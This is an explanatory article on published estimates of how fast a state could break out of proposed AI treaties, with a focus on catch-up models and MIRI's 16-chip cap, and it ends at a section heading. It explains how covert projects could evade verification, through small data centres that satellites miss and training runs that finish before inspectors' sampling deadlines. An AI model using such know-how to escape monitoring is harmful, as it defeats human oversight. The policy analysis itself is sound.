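# Published estimates of AI breakout time under proposed treaty regimes

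## What an AI breakout estimate measures

Breakout time is the time a state needs, from the moment it starts to violate or leave an agreement limiting AI development, to reach a stated level of AI capability. No such agreement is in force. The proposals would have the United States, China and other states hold back the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI systems at a given date. Most would do this by controlling the specialised chips that companies use to train those systems. A breakout estimate gives the number of months or years a cheating state would need to reach a dangerous capability, which a government would want to know before deciding whether to sign.

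The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), US negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had instructions to extend that time from weeks to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts breakout time under the deal at about 12 months, up from two to three months before the 2013 interim deal.

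Nuclear breakout time is the time needed to produce a fixed amount of material, by the usual benchmark 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association complains that people often mistake it for the time needed to build a working weapon. According to leaked reports of a threat assessment that Israel's defence minister received in June 2020, Iran was six months from having the material but about two years from a bomb. Some writers have applied the method to AI, and one proposal for a pause would aim for a breakout time of two to three years. AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, so each writer has to choose an endpoint, and two estimates with different endpoints can differ without contradicting each other.

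### The five inputs

Every AI breakout estimate depends on five inputs: the violator's starting capability, the point that counts as breakout, the compute (computing power) the violator can use, how fast that compute grows, and how much the violator can draw on other people's ideas.

The starting point matters more for AI than for uranium because AI systems help build their successors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between two milestones: the Automated Coder, an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering, and top-expert-dominating AI, which surpasses human experts in every scientific field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Part of the speed-up comes from compute, which doubles every six months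 in the scenario. Under the same equations, a project that started at the halfway mark with only the chips available on the scenario's first day would need about seven and a half months to finish.

A finish line can be an amount of computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer), a milestone such as top-expert-dominating AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty article, *Article II*, applies the word to any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a system might pass that test before it outdid human experts in every science. Finish lines in FLOP have a different weakness, which is that the same number of FLOP produces more capability each year. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements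 to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute does not stop AI progress, because better data and algorithms still improve the models that developers train below the limit.

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second. A secret project may be limited to the chips it hid at the start, but a state that has openly left an agreement can build new data centres quickly. Finke cites data from the research institute Epoch AI in which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months.

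The literature uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of the leader's methods to a follower, such as a violator, which speeds the follower up without more chips. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so its effect is strong while the follower is far behind and shrinks to nothing as the follower catches up. After that, the follower has only its own research.

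### The time for one training run

Three different quantities go by the name of breakout time. The easiest to calculate is the time to complete one large training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. It takes a single division:

time = training FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves; memory and network delays account for the rest. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods, uses the formula in this form. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify limits on training, sets utilisation at 100%, the cautious choice for an inspector.

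Suppose a state has 500,000 H100-equivalents and wants to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, its chips deliver 500,000 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 2.5 × 10^20, FLOP per second, so the run takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. Fifty per cent is a little high, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 clusters. At those rates the run would take 27 to 30 days.

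The table below repeats the division at 50% utilisation for past and projected runs, using the FLOP figures Shavit lists. The right-hand column is for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives that as the size above which satellites reliably find a data centre.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 500,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
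|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 21 minutes | 17 hours |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 3 hours | 6 days |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 6 days | 10 months |
| The example above | 5 × 10^26 | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| Projected model with 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 20 months | 82 years |

The bottom right-hand figure of 82 years is not a forecast, because nobody would run the same chips for that long. Over such a long period, the growth of the chip stock matters far more than its initial size.

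### Why 23 days is not the time to superintelligence

A state that finishes the run in the example has roughly a copy of an existing model, and only if it also has the training data, the code and people who know how to use them. To get past the frontier, its researchers have to find out what works. They must run many experiments, train a new model, run more experiments to learn why it falls short, and then train another, with each generation helping to build the next. All of this work competes for the same chips. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the leading developer puts half of its compute into capability research and doubles its total compute every six months, but still needs 18 months to get from one milestone to the other.

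Chips also matter less for research than for a single training run. With four times the chips, a training run takes a quarter of the time. For research, Gan assumes rather than measures an elasticity of 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. This should worry anyone who would rely on chip limits alone, because if inspectors take away 99% of a project's chips, a given training run takes a hundred times as long, but research at a given level of capability slows only tenfold.

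So the training formula gives a lower bound for a violator that already knows exactly what to do, and little more than that.

Catch-up time is a different quantity. It is the time a follower needs to match the capability of a leader that has halted. The follower can copy, because the capability it is aiming for already exists. Catch-up time is not the same as the follower's lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. A follower six months behind may need more than six months to catch up once the leader stops, because fewer and fewer new methods are left to pick up, or less if its own compute is growing fast.

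The time to top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence is harder to estimate than either. Nobody has built such a system, so an estimate requires a theory of how AI progress responds to compute, ideas and AI's own help with research, extrapolated beyond existing data. A short catch-up time also doesn't imply a short time to the later milestones. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that advances in secret overtakes a paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. Users of the model have to make their own strategic judgement about whether being overtaken temporarily amounts to a defeat.

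### Hidden chips and open withdrawal

How much compute a violator has depends largely on whether it wants to keep the violation secret. Shavit designs for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Such a state would run a covert project, a secret AI programme that uses chips hidden from inspectors, and it might have few of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% for all covert projects combined.

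A state that withdraws openly can use every data centre on its territory, which may give it many times the compute of a covert project. Breakout time under the same agreement can therefore be long for a state that cheats in secret but short for one that withdraws. The Iranian figure had the same ambiguity. It assumed that Iran would use all its available material and equipment, and Defense One notes that breakout would have taken much longer from secret sites alone.

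In an intermediate case, a state stays in the agreement but misuses chips it has declared. These chips are plentiful, but inspectors know where they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts its 28 candidate verification methods partly by case, with separate groups for covert projects, declared high-risk organisations and declared chips.

Treaty drafters usually deal with open withdrawal through a notice period, but two proposals differ widely on its length. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require 12 months, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Finke recommends four months, so that if an outsider acquires enough chips to rival the signatories and starts to build, they can withdraw in time to stay ahead.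 Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Neither period is a breakout time, and a state bent on breaking out might ignore both. The 2025 draft's notes mention a sturdier option, which is to place key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. That would reduce the compute a departing state could take with it.

### Breakout time and detection time

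Other treaty members know at once when a country withdraws openly, but they may discover a covert project late or never. If discovery takes 13 months, a country with a breakout time of one year will break out before the others know about the project.

Gan requires that the time to detect a secret advance plus the time to restart development be shorter than the violator's catch-up time. If the agreed pause is due to end before the violator could catch up, its end limits the exposure instead. Suppose catch-up takes 12 months and the other side needs four months to restart its own programme. Its response window, the time in which it can still act usefully on a violation, is eight months. If inspectors find the project in month five, there are three months to spare. If they find it in month nine, it is too late to respond, even though the violator has not yet caught up.

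Shavit also separates the length of a training run from the inspectors' deadline for detecting it. In the paper's worked cases, inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Under that standard, the 23-day run in the example could finish, and its owner could copy the resulting model, before inspectors detected the run. Shavit proposes that inspectors who want to catch a run in progress set their threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sample chips on a rolling basis.

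Detection time and breakout time also tend to lengthen together, so a long breakout time is less reassuring than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller sites employ fewer people, leave fewer records and look more like ordinary buildings, which are very common. In the table, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs more than three years for a run that the larger stock completes in 23 days. But satellites may begin to miss sites of about that size, and an undetected project would have time to finish the run.

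The published estimates cover three situations, each with different inputs. With no agreement in force, they measure how long the follower would take to catch up, given all its own chips and whatever methods leak from the leader. Under a tight compute cap, a legal limit on the chips that anyone may hold at one site without monitoring, a violator has to assemble its project from small stocks. Under consolidation, owners move their AI chips into a limited number of declared data centres that other parties can inspect, and the estimate depends on what a covert project could do with the chips that never arrived.

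## No agreement in force: how soon a rival catches up

Without an agreement, a country that wants to catch up has no reason to hide its work, and the leading country has to decide alone whether to race, slow down or stop. Writers usually place the United States ahead of China and ask how long it could stop AI development before China caught up.

### Measured lags

Finke assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. That is the average gap Epoch AI found for 2023 to December 2025 using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, its analysts measured how long ago the best US model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which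 OpenAI had released in March 2023.

A later comparison by Epoch AI covers January to May 2026 and divides models by openness instead of nationality. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind closed ones on average. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. The four-month average uses a lenient test, under which an open model has caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average is six months. The gap in scores on the same index was eight points, or about seven months of progress, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

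Other testers get similar numbers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Inc. Russia reports that the US standards institute NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

By November 2026 the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to distil US models (train their own models on the outputs of stronger US ones).

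Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The 3% is a difference in scores, not a time lag, and it can shrink simply because the leading models have few questions left to get right.

The true lags are probably somewhat longer than the measured ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. No public index measures how far Chinese models are behind the models US companies have internally, which is the gap someone planning a pause would want to know.

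### Why a lag is not a catch-up time

The lags above come from a period when the leader kept advancing and the follower kept learning from it. After a halt, the leader no longer produces new advances for the follower to learn from, so catching up can take longer than the lag.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered. It gives no calculation for the one-year estimate.

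In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a slowdown in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If the AI Futures Project is right, a complete halt could last about twice as long as the lead. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

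### Gan's formula

Gan turns the argument about copying into an equation. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, written a, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap is left. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

a + δG

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. Starting from an initial gap G₀, after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

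Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

The raw lead, measured in months, is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at the speed it had before the halt, when it was keeping pace with the leader. That is G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

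T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, meaning catch-up takes exactly as long as the lead. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion.

If the lead is six months and catch-up takes 12, the ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Diffusion therefore accounts for 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt, and δ is about 13% a month. The table below shows this catch-up from an initial gap of 100 points.

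| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed.

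### Where the 12 months come from

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and worked backwards to the diffusion share, which nobody has measured, so none of this is evidence that catching up takes a year. If catch-up still takes 12 months, the share has to be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

The table shows how much the catch-up time depends on the diffusion share. Each entry is the time in months that the formula gives for one combination of lead and share. The three 12-month entries are Gan's own cases, and the others were calculated from the same ratios.

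| Raw lead | No diffusion | 58% diffusion | 80% diffusion | 94% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 months | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Someone who accepts a six-month lead could defend any catch-up time from six to 18 months, depending on the share they chose. The benchmark data cannot be used to determine which catch-up time is right, because the US frontier kept moving throughout the period they cover.

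The formula also assumes that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap. But a halted leader might keep selling access to its best model, and if the follower could keep distilling from it at the old rate, it would catch up sooner. The AI Futures Project warns that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after they build it. Stealing the leader's model would close the whole gap at once, which the formula doesn't account for because it assumes diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month.

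### A follower that speeds up

The simple formula holds the follower's research speed constant. In his full model, Gan lets compute grow and lets better AI speed up research. He measures time from when the leader reaches the Automated Coder, with the follower six months behind, and fits the model to the same 12 months. Diffusion then closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

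The fit implies a weak follower, whose own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same date and capability. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a developer could reach that pace with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That share seems very low for China, though perhaps not impossible. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which is about 9% of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 and about 1% of its speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4. The comparison is rough because a training run is only part of a research programme.

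A stronger follower catches up much faster. Gan keeps the six-month lag but has the follower rely less on diffusion and more on its own research. Catch-up takes 9.1 months when diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress and 7.6 months when it supplies 41%. To keep pace without diffusion, a follower needs half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier, because compute doubles every six months in the model. That follower catches up in six months. A follower with no diffusion and as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than its lag, because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

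Making the follower weaker buys less time than one might expect. In the simple formula, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months, and so does cutting diffusion by 10%. Gan also tries larger cuts in the full model:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
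| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

He uses the changes to research to represent chip restrictions, and the change to diffusion to represent better protection of algorithms. The pressures on chips and distillation that Tom's Hardware describes would therefore both lengthen the catch-up, but even halving diffusion adds only about three months.

The 12 months are strictly a catch-up time, since there is no agreement to break out of. They also work as a breakout estimate if both countries agree to pause and the follower starts cheating on the first day, because the same equations then apply. If the follower starts later, it needs less time, because compute has grown in the meantime. The follower has caught up when it reaches the level at which the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario that level is the Automated Coder, so the follower would still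 have to do all the work from there to reach top-expert-dominating AI.

### If the leader slows instead of halting

A leader need not stop completely. If it keeps advancing at a steady speed v, it adds v to the gap each month while the follower removes a + δG. The gap then moves towards a resting point:

G* = (v − a) / δ

Gan concludes from this that the follower eventually overtakes the leader if and only if the follower's own research moves faster than the leader and the leader doesn't reach the end of the race first.

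In the worked example, both countries advance at 16.7 points a month before the slowdown, and 3.4 of the follower's points come from its own research. The leader can therefore cut its speed by almost 80% and stay in front. If it halves its speed, the gap shrinks from 100 points and levels off near 37. If it slows to a tenth of its original speed, the follower passes it after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had halted.

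The slowdown leaves the leader ahead but with less time in reserve. With a gap of 37 points, it could halt for just under seven months before the follower caught up, instead of 12.

In the full model the threshold is lower still. A leader that normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research can cut that to about 0.86% and keep its lead. The threshold is this low because the follower's research is so weak and because, at an elasticity of 0.5, the leader needs only 1.7% of its former research compute to keep 13% of its pace. If the leader spends 0.5% of its compute on capability research and a quarter on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 5% on capability research, the leader stays ahead throughout, but the time for which it could halt falls as low as 4.5 months.

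The AI Futures Project tells people who fear losing to China that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. This works only if the United States notices in time and can restart quickly, and a long slowdown leaves less time for both.

### How fast a rival could build

A government that saw its rival halt might spend heavily on AI, and the speed of construction would then limit its gains. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what a US national project could achieve if it pooled the country's private AI chips and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme. By the end of 2027 the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500 times the largest known when the paper was written. The 23-day run in the previous section's example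 would take about ten hours on that many chips.

They estimated training compute in two ways. Dividing the money by the price of computing power gave 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP for a 100-day run. Extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue gave 27 million chips and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, but Berg and Ho think the government could claim some of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. They expect chips to run short before power does. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for trial runs before such a large jump, however many chips they have.

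This gives a rough ceiling on compute, and therefore a minimum time for any project that needs more. It is not a breakout estimate, because it gives no date at which anyone reaches a dangerous capability. It is also about the leader, and China does not have the same access to chips.

Pooling a country's existing chips is one step the project could take quickly. Berg and Ho calculate that it would multiply the compute behind the country's largest project by four to five. If a follower could do the same, and the pace of its research roughly doubled as a result, the catch-up time in the simple formula would fall from 12 months to about eight. The assumed doubling is generous, because it treats all of the follower's earlier research as having come from its largest project.

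New data centres take longer. Finke bases his four-month notice period on the fastest build so far rather than the 12 months planned for a gigawatt-scale site. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, while 16 months would normally be considered very impressive for a similar project.

Finke assumes that the treaty's members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's build-up. A four-month notice period for withdrawal would let them leave at about the time the fastest builder finished, so they would have no margin in the worst case but eight months if construction took a year. Four months is fairly short for a notice period, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 international agreements.

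The construction times imply a minimum for how soon the outsider could catch up, although the notice period itself is not an estimate of this. Four months of building and a 100-day training run take a little over seven months in total, or about 15 months if the building takes a year. The minimum would be lower if a treaty set its limit so low that a much smaller site was enough to break it, because, as Finke points out, small data centres may be quicker to build.

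## A cap of 16 chips per unmonitored site: the case for a very long breakout

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents at any site that inspectors do not monitor. A site with 16 would need about 2,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size used in the earlier example. That estimate holds only if the violator keeps to the chip cap, trains a model from scratch and never gets a better algorithm.

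### The terms

The agreement would begin with the United States and China and then add as many other countries as possible. MIRI thinks the agreement has to be global. If only the United States paused, MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused, it estimates that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models of any size, but further training of them would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

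Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The treaty's governing council could limit annual chip production, so that no member accumulated enough chips to reach superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty.

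The agreement has no end date. MIRI wants the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which it thinks could take decades. It accepts that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but doubts that it would be enough. A halt lasting decades needs either a very long breakout time or enforcement fast enough to make up for a short one.

### Why 10^24 FLOP and why 16 chips

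Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting method, don't help. They predict a model's statistical error from the size of its training run, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and nobody has a reliable way to infer real-world abilities from that error.

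MIRI therefore set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the training compute of some capable models that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms available when the agreement starts.

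The chip cap is meant to ensure that a site small enough to escape monitoring should also be too slow to exceed the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cap would affect very few private individuals. A lower cap would be even harder to enforce, though MIRI has considered one. Scher (2025) put the cap at eight in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier draft. The treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the cap at 16 and mentions eight as a possible revision.

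MIRI defines breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Neither MIRI nor Scher, in the talk, estimates how long a successful attempt would take under this regime. The caps imply the long durations below, but MIRI has not published them as forecasts. MIRI also concedes that a country that flouted the agreement might succeed quickly, because the chips would still exist.

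### What one site could do

At 50% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents deliver 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second (16 × 10^15 × 0.5). MIRI's durations are half as long as this rate implies because MIRI assumes the violator trains in FP8, an 8-bit number format that roughly doubles an H100's speed. The table gives both durations.

| Training run on 16 chips | FLOP | At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip | In FP8 |
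|---|---|---|---|
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 14 days | 7 days |
| Limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| Ban on new training runs | 10^24 | 4 years | 2 years |
| The example of a frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

The site could not complete a 2,000-year run in practice. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, and 16 of them would not have enough memory to train a frontier model. A 10^24 FLOP run, which would take two to four years, is conceivable, but MIRI says that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that inspectors might detect it.

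The second row is more troubling than the fourth, because a violator could download a model instead of spending 2,000 years training one from nothing. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A 16-chip site could give one of these models the maximum permitted amount of further training in five months. Nobody knows how much more capable that would make it.

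### The objection that the cap is too strict

One reader of the proposal used the 2,000-year figure to argue that MIRI had set the cap needlessly low, since the ban would end long before such a run could finish. The largest models so far have not caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought it would be enough for training one to take 50 years. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, that gives a cap of about 64 H100-equivalents.

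One of the proposal's authors replied that they had a different endpoint for breakout in mind. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a site with 64 chips could complete such a run in a year, or in six months using FP8. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the agreement should prevent a violator from matching 2025's frontier models or from training anything above a much lower limit.

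The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also too small. At the threefold annual improvement that MIRI cites, algorithms would be ten times better about two years into a 50-year ban.

### What better algorithms do to the cap

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen. MIRI adds that the trend appears much faster in more recent data, but gives no figure. The table below therefore includes assumed rates of sixfold and sixtyfold to illustrate what "much faster" might mean.

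The 2,000-year run becomes a four-year run once the compute needed has fallen 500-fold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, that takes ln(500) / ln(r) years. A violator could finish sooner than by starting a four-year run then if it waited a little longer for better algorithms and trained for less time. The last column gives the earliest date at which a single 16-chip site could finish.

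| Annual fall in compute needed | Years until a 500-fold fall | Years until one chip can do the work of 16 | Earliest finish, in years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the time needed falls from 2,000 years to about eight, with seven years of waiting followed by 11 months of training. The resulting model would match a 2025 frontier model, which is not a superintelligence.

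MIRI argues that if the compute needed falls threefold every year, the largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore must shrink at the same rate. A cap of 16 H100s would fall to one after two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

The limit on training runs has the same problem. MIRI set it at 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI describes as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the threefold annual rate, one year of algorithmic progress closes that gap. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so by then a legal run might well produce a model at least as good as DeepSeek-V3.

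These rates could be too high or too low. They are also averages, which hide sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. MIRI worries more about jumps than about steady progress because jumps may come with little warning.

On the other hand, researchers achieved the past rate while their supply of chips was growing quickly. With far fewer chips, they would run fewer experiments. If Gan's elasticity of 0.5 held for algorithms, cutting research compute by 99% would slow progress to a tenth of its former pace, and the 500-fold fall would take 57 years instead of 5.7. But MIRI's agreement would leave most chips switched on in declared data centres. Without a ban on research, the chips' owners could run any number of experiments below the training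 limits.

### The ban on research

In response, MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. The agreement would cover work that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. It could be extended to other AI approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

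Inspectors would enforce part of the research ban through the training limits. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and a new method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that illicit improvements would not make those runs dangerous.

The ban would have to work very well to support a halt of several decades. For a 500-fold fall to take 30 years, annual improvement would have to stay below about 23%, compared with 200% at a threefold annual rate. A single discovery as important as the transformer would cover almost a third of the distance at once.

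MIRI is optimistic that such a ban could be verified, mainly because few people do this work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers. But the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

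Scher calls verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points and says he is not sure these methods would work. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different approach to AI. A chip cap is also least useful against such projects.

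The methods also assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, inspectors would have to find out what people were asking existing models to work on, which Scher expects to be much harder than keeping track of a few thousand scientists. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the agreement would let people keep using every model that existed when it came into force.

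### Violators who ignore the cap

The bound for a single site weakens if many small sites work together, which the agreement would forbid. A state that cheats would also have little reason to stop at 16 chips, since it would want the largest cluster it thought inspectors would miss.

The table shows how hard MIRI thinks it is to find clusters of different sizes, alongside its timetable for registering them. The run times assume 50% utilisation and today's algorithms.

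| H100-equivalents at one site | How hard to find | Registration due | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 6 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 8 months | 320 years |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 4 years | 2,000 years |

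In FP8 all the run times halve, so for clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each registration deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. This is the closest MIRI comes to planning around a breakout time, although it is the time to reach the legal limit rather than superintelligence. The treaty article is stricter than the registration timetable and gives members 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the cap.

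A site with 1,000 chips that inspectors missed could break the training ban in under a month. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take it 32 years with today's algorithms, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it could produce an equivalent model in about four years. These figures are more relevant to a secret state project than those for 16 chips, though they are still times for a single training run.

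The cap makes no difference to a state that openly leaves the treaty and seizes its own declared data centres. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, such a state could repeat the frontier run in 23 days. Under MIRI's proposal, the other members would be relied on to stop it, first with diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the data centres. Consolidating chips in a few known places helps because it makes them easier to watch and disable.

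### Dismantling the chip supply

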